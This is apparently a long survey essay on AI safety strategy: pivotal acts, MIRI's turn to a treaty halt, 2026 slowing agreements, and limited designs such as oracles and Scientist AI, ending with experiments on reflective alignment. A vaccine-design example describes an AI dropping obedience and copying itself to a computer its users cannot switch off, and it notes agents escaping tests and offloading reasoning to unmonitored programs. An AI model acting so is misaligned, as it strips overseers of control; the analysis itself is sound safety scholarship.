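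Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such acts are. Another commenter thought that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need an explosive warhead, so a false alarm would mean firing something like a missile, possibly into Russia or China. Someone else doubted that any software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI could be safe from hacking by one.

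Critch asked his readers to assume the immune system would work, so the example cannot show that a process would end the danger. Yudkowsky's questions show that a process would need coercion too. But it matters who does the coercing. Treaties already give states the authority to inspect one another's nuclear sites, and a country that thinks the inspectors have gone too far can complain or withdraw. A company that sends nanomachines into other people's data centres has no such authority, and its targets cannot object beforehand.

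A reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked people not to rule out single acts before they had looked for the best plan. The commenter pointed out that "safer" can mean causing less harm oneself or reducing harm overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing caused much greater harm. Similarly, a careful laboratory that has to satisfy many institutions is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but a careless one may overtake it. This is a good argument against pointless delay but a weaker one against outside checks on the AI, since a laboratory that is wrong about its own system may have no other way to find out.

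### The search for one heroic act

Some critics would drop the concept of a pivotal act altogether. They think it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. They argue that people who use the concept divide actions into pivotal and non-pivotal, AI systems into those strong enough for a pivotal act and those too weak for one, and safety tools into those that work on strong systems and those that work only on weak ones. Each division turns a matter of degree into a yes or no, until any gradual improvement looks useless. The critics would rather look for forces that push the whole industry in a good direction. For example, developers might put more effort into alignment because aligned systems work and sell better.

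Proponents answer that a specific plan looks harder because people can see its flaws. A vague hope that many small improvements will add up has flaws too, but nobody has examined it closely enough to find them.

The objection is weaker against the proponents' demand for a specific plan than against their demand for a single act. Anyone who relies on market forces still has to explain what happens when one developer finds it cheaper to ignore them. But the plan could combine modest measures instead of relying on a single act.

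### Who gives the orders

Yudkowsky saw a moral hazard in task AI that would remain even if the AI were perfectly obedient. Its users keep giving it orders after their first success has made them extremely powerful. The makers of a sovereign, as Arbital points out, face temptation mainly while they are building it, when they may have no more power than anyone else, because it no longer takes their orders once it is running.

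Suppose a board of nine people has used a task AI to shut down every unauthorised AI project. A month later, a hostile government threatens to arrest the board members, who could order the AI to disable that government's army. Later, a candidate who wants to dissolve the board is leading in the polls. Each order would be limited in scope, and the AI could carry it out exactly as intended. If the board had a 2 per cent chance of abusing its power with each order, independently of the others, the chance of at least one abuse in fifty orders would be about 64 per cent.

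A system that does one job and stops is much better in this respect, as long as it is used only once. But the board could keep a copy or build another. And if the act needs constant enforcement, someone must stay in charge.

Defenders of pivotal acts take moral hazard seriously and agree that a healthy worldwide collaboration would be the best way to manage AGI. Without one, they think whoever is able to act should end the immediate danger, then hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. If the Romans had locked in their morality forever, the result would have been terrible, and the same may be true of ours. Some defenders add that people competent enough to align an AGI will probably also be wise enough to give up power, and that the researchers they know already want to. This is weak evidence, because those researchers have never had such power. A plan would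 be more reassuring if it named the institution that would take over and let that institution remove the AGI's operators.

### How rival states might respond

A pivotal act could also provoke governments. One commenter on Critch's post asked what a laboratory would do after melting the world's GPUs, since every government would treat it as an enemy. The commenter argued that the laboratory would need an AI that could defeat every army to survive, and would then have to govern or persuade the defeated countries. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one. Wentworth replied that a pivotal act need not provoke governments and suggested AI-driven propaganda as an example, though he did not think it was a very good one.

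Other states might sabotage a project before it could carry out a pivotal act. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no major power would tolerate a rival approaching a monopoly on superintelligence. A rival that kept control of its AI could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control might get everyone killed, so other states would have reason to sabotage the project in either case. They could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and eventually bomb the data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers.

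Limiting an AI would not by itself remove this threat. A foreign intelligence service that discovers a large secret training run cannot easily tell whether the resulting AI will do one job and stop or rule indefinitely. Even if it could tell, the one job might be to destroy its country's AI industry. A short operation makes the threat worse in one way, because rivals who expect the decisive job to take only a few days have to strike before it starts.

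If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about sabotage, states can already stop at least some AI projects without an AGI, which would count against Yudkowsky's claim that ordinary human effort cannot stop them. But deterrence works only against projects that rivals can find and damage. It is most plausible while training requires enormous data centres, and would weaken if better algorithms allowed small groups to build AGI on hardware that nobody was watching. A state might also misjudge a rival's progress, or respond to an attack on a data centre by attacking something else.

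### MIRI's change of strategy

The institute most closely associated with pivotal acts now campaigns for governments to stop AI development. MIRI (2017) set out its earlier view in a fundraising appeal, reasoning backwards from a good long-term future:

1. To decide well about the long-term future, humanity needs a stable period in which nobody has to hurry.
2. The stable period can begin only after the "acute risk period" ends, when AGI no longer threatens to cause a catastrophe at any moment.
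3. Ending the acute risk period will probably take some new technology, and the likeliest way to get it soon enough is for task-directed AGI to do a small set of science and engineering jobs.
4. The AGI should be aligned and have only the minimum capabilities for those jobs, because each extra capability makes alignment harder.
5. Its developers need a technological lead large enough to spend time on safety, strong security, trustworthy leadership and a detailed understanding of what each part of the system is doing.
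6. To have that understanding, developers must choose approaches to AGI that are relatively easy to align from the start.

MIRI did not think any existing project met all of its conditions. Some readers thought the list was MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list described the most likely route to a good outcome, and that MIRI was working only on the last step. Other readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI wanted developers to do as little safety work as they could.

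By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about the research directions they had started in 2017 and were looking for a new plan. In 2023 the institute changed course. MIRI (2024) lists its new objectives as policy, communications and research, with the policy work aimed at an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had become relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop for very long periods. By December of that year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

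MIRI still aims for a stable period, but it now expects to reach it through a treaty instead of a limited AGI. Many states would have to carry out the treaty together, so it resembles what Critch calls a pivotal process. However, MIRI did not give Critch's reasons for the change. It stopped expecting the technical work to be ready in time, which doesn't imply that a unilateral act would be wrong.

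MIRI's Technical Governance Team has since drafted an example of such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while people keep access to current systems. Its main provisions limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research. The treaty needs both because a limit on training alone would fail gradually as better algorithms got more out of the same computation, which was Yudkowsky's objection to voluntary restraint.

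MIRI (2025) planned to keep working out in 2026 how to halt the development of superintelligence, from the broad plan down to the details. In June 2026, it reported in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) that it had published an article in *The Hill* urging the US government to lead a global halt.

### Agreed slowing in late 2026

Companies and governments now openly discuss slowing AI development, but they have agreed to very little. Voluntary commitments are fragile while companies compete. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

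The mood changed after AI agents broke out of their tests and attacked real organisations over the summer. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. According to ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it. Evaluators can discover that a company is moving too fast, but only the other two steps would slow it down, and both require rivals to act together.

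Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). But the pause bound only OpenAI, which decides for itself when to resume.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord gives no one the power to halt a project, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence'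 Czar* (2026).

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. MIRI has collected statements going back to 2017 in which Chinese officials and other prominent figures express willingness to cooperate on AI governance. A halt would probably require letting foreign inspectors into data centres, which is a much bigger concession than agreeing to talk. An incident channel could be useful much sooner, because a government that detects a suspicious training run in the other's territory could ask about it before deciding whether to attack.

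## Choosing the kind of system

A group that has decided to attempt a particular job still has to choose what kind of AI to build. Theorists have proposed several designs that might be safer than a general-purpose agent because each lacks something such an agent would have. What a design lacks also determines which jobs it can do.

### Why abilities are hard to remove

Engineers could not simply build a general AI and take out the dangerous part. As Arbital points out, a general AI has no separate modules for cars and planes that would let them weaken its ability to design one without affecting the other. Its knowledge of engines, metal fatigue and air resistance applies to both, so damaging that knowledge to prevent it from designing planes would also make its car designs worse. If engineers leave the knowledge intact, the AI can work out much of aircraft design for itself.

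Others have suggested curbing an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion". This assumes the AI is built like a person. A system that chooses the action with the highest expected utility has no separate drive to remove, because its ambition follows from the calculation.

One way around the problem is to build a narrow system from the start. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest using a general model to train specialised ones, which would inherit some of its skill but know only the relevant branch of science. Designers can also leave the AI's knowledge alone and restrict something they control directly, such as how they train it or what it can act on.

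### Known-algorithm systems

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a powerful AI that is built from algorithms people understand and does not modify itself extensively. Its advantage might come from the amount of computing power it uses. In Arbital's example, the builders run something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computers, and the system becomes good enough to solve protein folding and build nanotechnology. People continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve.

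An AI that rewrites itself may discard its safeguards, as the purchasing agent would delete its spending cap. This problem of reflective stability matters less if the AI never rewrites itself. Such an AI is also easier to monitor, because it keeps representing the world in a form its builders recognise. It is non-reflective in that it does not modify itself, but it may still know a good deal about itself.

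Builders of a non-reflective AI give up whatever ability it could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knows how much that is, and if it is a lot, a less careful group will overtake them. This was one of MIRI's reasons for not limiting its research to non-reflective designs.

A ban on self-modification might also fail, because an AI that would prefer to think differently could build something outside itself to do the thinking. People cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic faster, so they invented calculators. An AI designing a protein, for example, could write a small program to search for candidates, then a better one that chooses its own search methods. Before long, the important reasoning would be happening in a program that nobody was monitoring.

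Yudkowsky and Bagiński, in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, point out that for a known-algorithm system to avoid heavy optimisation, its builders must make it powerful without a process that strongly optimises it, and the system must then refrain from optimising itself. They consider the second condition harder to meet.

### Whether self-modification is a separate problem

Commenting on the Arbital article, Christiano doubted that self-modification deserved its own category, because he saw no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and one that designs AI. Engineers already build AI with powerful software, and that software will improve until human help adds nothing. He argued that if people can control this year's AI systems, letting those systems help design next year's will not make next year's much harder to control.

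He could see this going wrong in one way, if the AI systems were much better at making AI capable than at making it controllable. That problem comes from the tools' uneven abilities, and it would arise even if the tools were not AI systems that needed controlling. Refusing their help would be like accepting any other inefficient method for the sake of safety, and it would work only if competitors did the same. If an AI began building successors that nobody had asked for, its developers would already have lost control of it.

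Yudkowsky thought the uneven case was extremely likely. He expected AI systems that create AI algorithms to help "not at all" with alignment. He cited Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, as a precedent. It could improve itself to some extent, but Lenat had to handle all the problems of control. Yudkowsky thought a known-algorithm system would be useful to a large organisation, perhaps one with a lead in algorithms. Such an organisation might be able to reach AGI using methods it understood, and could then refuse the gains from opaque, AI-designed algorithms without falling behind a medium-sized rival that accepted them.

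Christiano agreed that researchers can test a new AI design by running it, but may need a person to judge whether alignment work is any good. He thought people's comparative advantage might therefore be greatest in alignment, but this did not mean AI would be no help. He also agreed that frequent redesign makes control harder, since a failure in one generation can carry over into the next.

Yudkowsky most wanted people to keep understanding the system. He did not object to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, even though one could describe it as a network improving itself, because it does not change the algorithm so much that people no longer know what is going on. People could also lose that understanding if another AI designed the system, or if human engineers made it too complicated. Christiano is therefore right that a ban on self-modification would draw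 the line in an odd place.

### When developers use AI to build AI

By 2019, AI was already doing some of the work of building AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) lists programs that had found better neural network designs and training methods, although people still had to define what the programs searched through.

A program that searches for better network designs does not modify itself. It helps to design another system, which Christiano considers the same problem.

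The share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to how well people understand the result, since engineers can understand code that a machine wrote and lose track of code they wrote themselves. But reading code takes time, and if an AI adds three lines for every line the staff write, they have four times as much to review. A company that wanted to keep to known algorithms would have to measure how much of each new design its staff could explain.

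Today's large neural networks also fail the known-algorithm condition for an older reason. People understand the algorithm that trains a network much better than they understand what the network learns. As Bengio and colleagues note, a network's weights and activations are not interpretable by default, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario requires that people can monitor the AI's thoughts. Training also optimises the network heavily before anyone uses it. Banning AI-designed AI would therefore not be enough to meet the condition, because developers would also need much better tools for interpreting networks.

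### Behaviourist genies

A behaviourist genie would understand material objects and technology in great depth but could model minds only in a few approved ways. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads.

Arbital hopes this restriction would prevent several problems. An AI that modelled a person in great detail might create a conscious being inside its computations, and would also be well equipped to manipulate its users. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* adds that the AI should not model distant superintelligences, and that limits on modelling minds would make self-improvement somewhat harder. The AI would have less self-knowledge than other designs, though one version could still modify itself.

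This kind of genie might build the brain-uploading device, since it could understand scanners and cells without predicting what any particular person would think. It might also invent nanotechnology. It could not do alignment research or write a persuasive speech, and its users could not rely on it to understand what they meant by an order.

One of the two ways to build such a system is to give the AI an internal check that detects when a problem is becoming a problem about minds and sends it to an approved model. The check would need to recognise anything that might be a person, be hard to circumvent, and still let through enough ordinary computation for the AI to work. It would also have to catch indirect cases, such as when predicting whether a chemical will reach the laboratory by Thursday involves predicting the behaviour of warehouse staff and drivers.

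Alternatively, designers could start with a known-algorithm system that has little ability to model people, and have human monitors approve each new subject before the system thinks about it. Arbital raises the concern that such a system might try to set up a new area of human modelling once per second. That would produce 86,400 requests a day, and at one minute per request, checking them would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

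One commenter on Arbital thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. The commenter also argued that an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble in some other way. This is a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone. According to Arbital, a behaviourist genie would still need most of the other safety measures for genies. The loss of effectiveness matters less if the AI only has to do one engineering job, because skill with people might not help much with that job.

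### Asking for orders or predicting them

A genie gets its orders by asking people. Christiano preferred what he called act-based agents, which can predict what people would say if asked. He and Yudkowsky debated the difference in the comments on Arbital's article about task-directed AGI.

Christiano began by arguing that the only advantage a genie gains by asking its users is that it never mispredicts them. He considered constant human involvement impractical, and the amount needed could increase because people may need advice from other AI systems that also require human guidance.

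Yudkowsky thought asking gained much more. A cautious genie ordered to make a burrito has to avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large effects it expects. It does not have to predict what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. He expected it to be much harder to build a system that could predict all of people's preferences.

Christiano claimed that when the predictions were wrong, the mistakes would usually be mild. An AI that misjudges a preference does something slightly unwanted for a while, whereas a catastrophe requires an AI that competently pursues alien goals. To make the comparison exact, he proposed a "pseudo-genie", which is a modified version of a genie that is safe when people are involved. Whenever the original genie would consult someone, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts the reply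 and acts as if it had received it. Christiano did not expect it to predict that he would give an order that would obviously kill him.

Yudkowsky replied that this took the hardest part for granted. He argued that anyone with an AI design that did useful pivotal things and could kill people only through a mistaken prediction would already have solved the alignment problem in principle. He expected a powerful search to find a proposal that the user would approve by mistake and that would then kill them, even though the AI had correctly predicted the user's answer.

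Christiano then distinguished a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim was that the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would also have failed. The strong claim was that, if the human behaves sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could make the pseudo-genie fail where the original would not. He set aside the difficulty that the AI might believe it was in a simulation where an adversary was about to replace the human.

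Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, provided that skipping questions did not change how people answered the remaining ones. For example, a person who has not seen the previous 99 questions might answer the hundredth differently. But Yudkowsky doubted that the genies people would want to build could predict reliably at the most critical moments.

He argued against the strong claim by imagining ten barrels that a human can look into and the AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The human sees this as a ridiculous mistake, but the AI had no data that could have shown the tenth barrel was different. The barrels stand for human values that earlier answers do not fully reveal.

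His other worry was that small omissions could accumulate. Suppose an operator has a 1 per cent chance of raising a vital objection in each of 100 rounds, independently. A real genie would have a 63 per cent chance of hearing the objection at least once. A pseudo-genie that always acts on the likeliest reply would predict no objection in every round, so it would never stop, even though it would be right in 99 per cent of rounds. It could instead choose replies at random according to their predicted probabilities, but this would help only if it had estimated the chance of that objection correctly.

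The weak claim is plausible, but it gives little reason for a limited AI to stop consulting its operators. If a job involves 200 decisions that take ten minutes each, the operators spend about 33 hours on them, which is a short time to spend on a pivotal act. A pseudo-genie would also need the detailed model of its users that a behaviourist genie lacks. Christiano's case is stronger for AI systems that do ordinary work throughout the economy, because constant questions would make them uncompetitive.

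### Oracles

An oracle leaves all action to people, so it cannot itself release a pathogen or disable a rival's computers, and someone can examine its answer before using it. It could still design a vaccine, explain an experiment or help with alignment research. Relying on people causes delay, because they have to understand each answer and carry it out. Restricting the oracle to answers does not by itself remove any kind of reflection.

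An oracle's answers can also influence the world. Bengio and colleagues point out that an oracle that maximises its long-term accuracy might find ways to make the world more predictable. Even if an oracle optimises only the accuracy of its present answer, more than one answer may be correct. Suppose depositors ask whether their bank will fail this week. If the oracle puts the probability at 2 per cent, they leave their money in and the bank survives, but if it puts the probability at 98 per cent, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Either forecast could be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle gives.

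One remedy is to ask for a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it. Such a forecast can be correct under that assumption and still mislead the depositors, who will see it and may want to know what will happen when they do.

### AI services

Drexler proposes spreading broad abilities across many systems instead of building a single agent that has them all. Each system would provide a service, such as translation, engineering design or testing. One of the services would be developing new services. Together they could do the work people expect from a superintelligence.

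Drexler uses translation as an example. An excellent translation system might need superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another, and the task ends when the translation is done. If its developers train it for quality and efficiency, it should use that knowledge only to translate, and it has no need to plan for the future of the world.

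A separate development process builds and upgrades the translator, and neither has to rewrite itself. Drexler describes this as stable systems building stable systems, which people can test extensively before use. The arrangement is therefore non-reflective in the sense that it doesn't involve self-modification, but the development process still designs successors. If that process produces systems nobody understands, Yudkowsky's worry about AI-designed algorithms applies to them too.

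The AI services Drexler proposes could do most engineering jobs, and he suggests using them to strengthen defences against dangerous agents. But he acknowledges that they could also help people build such agents and empower bad actors. Someone would have to combine the right services to carry out a pivotal act, and other people could combine similar services for their own purposes. Drexler's design makes the owners' choices more important, so it does little to reduce the moral hazard that worried Yudkowsky.

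### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, wants to build a system without goals, which he and his colleagues called Scientist AI in 2025. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act and the pursuit of goals, and argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only actions would be to give probabilities as answers.

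Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. It averages over many theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the evidence. A theory that includes a hidden agent needs extra information to describe the agent. Each extra bit halves the theory's initial probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely before the system considers the data. The system also starts fresh with each question, which makes it harder for a hidden goal to persist.

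*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument for LawZero, Bengio's research organisation. Their system, the Predictor, learns from statements that distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". If a person writes that they would do anything to avoid death, the Predictor treats this as evidence about the writer, not as an attitude to copy. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions, so although it may forecast the effects of its own answers, it gains nothing by bringing about one effect instead of another. It would therefore have some self-knowledge but no goals of its own to examine.

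A separate guardrail uses the Predictor to decide whether to release each answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the odds of the harm above an overall limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

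$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

All possible Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest proportion of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that proportion within a group. If at most one in a billion Predictors in any group is dangerous before training, and training multiplies this proportion by at most a thousand, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

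The proof takes only a few lines, so the main question is whether the two numbers are small. The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small is that serious harm would require many mistakes. Suppose the Predictor is checking a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the proportion that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

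The theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent, and the figure is only an illustration. But mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that consistently underestimates how much flattery harms people could misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one in 100,000 Predictors had this flaw, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least $10^{-5}$, no matter how many messages the harm required. Bengio and colleagues have not established that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small for any specific scenario, and they say experiments could refute the claim but not certify it.

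A related weakness of the guardrail is that many individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable result. If each answer raises the odds of harm by 1 per cent and the effects compound, 100 answers multiply the odds by 2.7. The paper therefore assumes that even an ideal Predictor's answers stay within the overall limit. It also specifies what the system for labelling statements must do, but does not supply a finished algorithm.

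Scientist AI could propose experiments, forecast their results and help researchers investigate whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. It could also check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty before the agent could go ahead. Other checks would verify the system independently.

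But users could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and including the results in the next question. The 2026 proof covers dangers that arise inside the Predictor, but not dangers from agents that people build with it.

### Whether agents would outcompete tools

Oracles and Scientist AI are both tools in Karnofsky's sense, since they leave action to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that such systems will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, meaning that a system can learn to solve them by acting and receiving rewards for good results. For example, a tool might suggest an experiment and wait until the next day for a chemist to run it, while an agent with its own laboratory could run a hundred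 overnight and learn from each one.

A tool may also recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that its owner's resources allow. The AI is one of those resources and may be better than any employee at carrying out the plan, so the best plan could be to let the AI act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that companies want agents because their customers do.

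Defenders of tools reply that agents and tools can specialise. Training a model to predict a fixed dataset is a very efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. A large predictive model could therefore do most of the reasoning, while a smaller agent built around it takes actions. This keeps much of the intelligence in a part that has no goals of its own, but the combined system is still an agent.

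Bengio and colleagues reply more directly to the claim that scientific research requires an agent. Scientist AI could rank possible experiments by how much each is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct, and people could run the best ones. Nobody would need to train an agent to pursue discoveries, though people would still be slower than an automated laboratory.

Gwern is probably right about the market. Bengio and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents. But a group planning a pivotal act needs an AI that can finish a particular job before a rival causes a catastrophe, whether or not it is the most profitable kind. Suppose an agent could do the job in two months and people working with a tool would take ten months. The tool would be fast enough if the group had a two-year lead, the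 upper end of Yudkowsky's best case, but not if it had a three-month lead.

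## Testing whether a capable system can work without reflection

Any of these designs will probably have to be built from neural networks. A network learns its habits in training, so developers can't make it non-reflective by leaving out code. They can train the system to behave well and hope that it never examines its reasons for doing so. Whether this would work on a system strong enough for a difficult job is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it.

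### Reflective and unreflective alignment

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to be honest, helpful and polite. Afterwards the chatbot behaves well more often and is harder to trick into behaving badly. The training has improved its unreflective alignment, but the company has learned nothing about what the chatbot would value after a year of studying moral philosophy. Reflective alignment is more demanding because the chatbot's values would have to remain good after that year of study.

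Unreflective alignment comes in degrees, since a system might still behave well after ten minutes of self-examination but not after ten hours. Reflective alignment is closer to all or nothing, because the system's values settle either where its designers wanted or somewhere else.

Most current alignment work aims at unreflective AI, and there are good reasons to prefer it. An AI with reflectively stable values would resist later changes to them, so its designers would have to get the values right on the first attempt. Making an AI both stable and willing to accept correction has also proved difficult. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) recall that early theorists searched without success for a utility function that would make an agent do its job, leave it indifferent to shutdown and survive self-modification. A newer proposal relies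 on gaps in the AI's preferences, so that it neither favours nor opposes shutdown, but those gaps would have to persist across an enormous range of situations.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. It has greatly improved the behaviour of language models without trying to make them reflectively stable. Lucassen and his co-authors ask whether developers could hand alignment research to an AI before reflective stability becomes a problem.

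The drawback is that certain thoughts would turn an unreflectively aligned system against its users. Suppose an AI would decide to disobey if it spent an hour considering whether obedience was worthwhile. It is safe as long as it never does this, so its operators have to keep it from considering the question while it does its other work.

### From failing plans to values

An AI might reach the dangerous question just by being good at long jobs. The argument has four steps.

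1. Long jobs require stepping back, which means giving up a plan that is failing and returning to the goal it served. A system that never stepped back would follow its first idea to the end, and one that did so constantly would never get far with any idea.
2. The habit generalises. A chemist who gives up on a solvent, then on a reaction and finally on a whole method of synthesis uses the same skill each time. An AI would practise it in every subject and at every level of planning, so it would probably learn one general habit.
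3. The general habit reaches the AI's values. "Do what the users ask" becomes one more plan that may or may not serve something higher.
4. Alignment that cannot survive examination then breaks.

The fourth step assumes that an AI would change its values a great deal if it examined them, and its supporters argue for this by comparing the AI to people. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. Some of them also think the difference between pulling and pushing should not matter. Philosophers who try to reconcile such intuitions often adopt a simple principle that conflicts with common sense in many other cases. An AI trained to be both helpful and harmless might adopt a similar principle to reconcile its own conflicting values.

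One critic finds this account too human, since an AI need not feel any urge to tidy up its values. The critic accepts the first three steps but expects a simpler failure, in which the AI tries unusual interpretations of its goal that its training never covered, after every ordinary plan has failed.

Supporters of the argument admit that it is fragile because all four steps have to hold. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 41 per cent chance.

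### The Counterfactual Priority Change criterion

Lucassen and colleagues make the third step more precise by asking when a system should reconsider its plan. They describe the plan as a stack, with the highest aim at the top and the current action at the bottom. Static planning is the ability to write a good stack from scratch, while dynamic planning is the ability to change the stack as information arrives.

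Under the Counterfactual Priority Change (CPC) criterion, a system should step back if rebuilding the stack below some item, using everything it now knows, would change its current action. A system that steps back sooner wastes time working out the same plan again, and one that steps back later wastes time on a plan it will drop.

In symbols, let the stack be $g_1, \dots, g_n$, and let $P_I(g_1,\dots,g_i)$ be the action the system would arrive at if it kept only the first $i$ items and planned the rest again with its current information $I$. The system should step back if

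$$P_I(g_1,\dots,g_i) \neq g_n \quad \text{for some } i < n.$$

Suppose the vaccine designer has this stack:

1. Help people and avoid harming them.
2. Do what the users ask.
3. Design a vaccine against the new virus.
4. Base the vaccine on protein A.

A simulation now shows that protein A mutates so quickly that the vaccine would soon stop working. The AI keeps items 1 to 3, plans again and chooses protein B. The current action has changed, so the AI is right to step back. If it keeps only item 1, or only items 1 and 2, it still arrives at the users' request, then the same vaccine, then protein B. Its users would be happy with all of this.

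A few minutes later, the work on protein B is going well. Planning again from item 3 or item 2 changes nothing. But suppose the AI keeps only item 1, reconsiders how to help people, and concludes that the users will distribute the vaccine badly and that it could do better itself. Item 2 disappears from the stack, and the AI's new current action is to copy itself to a computer that the users cannot switch off. Under the criterion, the AI should therefore step back, although nothing has gone wrong with the vaccine.

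The published procedure checks the stack from the top down, so an AI that followed it exactly would reconsider obedience before the protein. The procedure always keeps the first item, so it would never replace "do what the users ask" if that were at the top. The danger in this example comes from treating obedience as a means to something else. Engineers cannot move obedience to the top, because a neural network has no written stack for them to edit.

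Lucassen and colleagues do not expect real systems to follow the criterion exactly, since replanning from every level before each action would take a lot of time and computation. They predict that more capable systems will come closer to it. This prediction is less convincing for the top of the stack than for the bottom, because an AI could learn to save time by not reconsidering its highest aims if doing so almost never improved its work during training.

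### Three experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2024, Lucassen and colleagues ran three experiments on OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The first tested whether the models changed strategy when they should have according to the criterion. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations and told them to start by factoring and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. GPT-4 then read each solution in steps of 50 characters and judged where the switch happened. This method was 98.5 per cent accurate on artificial solutions with known switching points.

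The researchers also stopped each solution at intervals and asked the model whether it should try a different approach. In one version the model could reason at length first, and in the other it had to answer at once. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would recommend a change only at the point where it had actually switched. GPT-4's recommendations rose clearly just before the switch. GPT-3.5-turbo's did not, and its curve was almost the opposite of the ideal.

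The paper presents this result as a set of curves and gives no number for how closely either model followed the criterion. The answers also depended on how the researchers worded the question. Several wordings passed their checks equally well but produced conflicting answers, so the researchers chose one arbitrarily.

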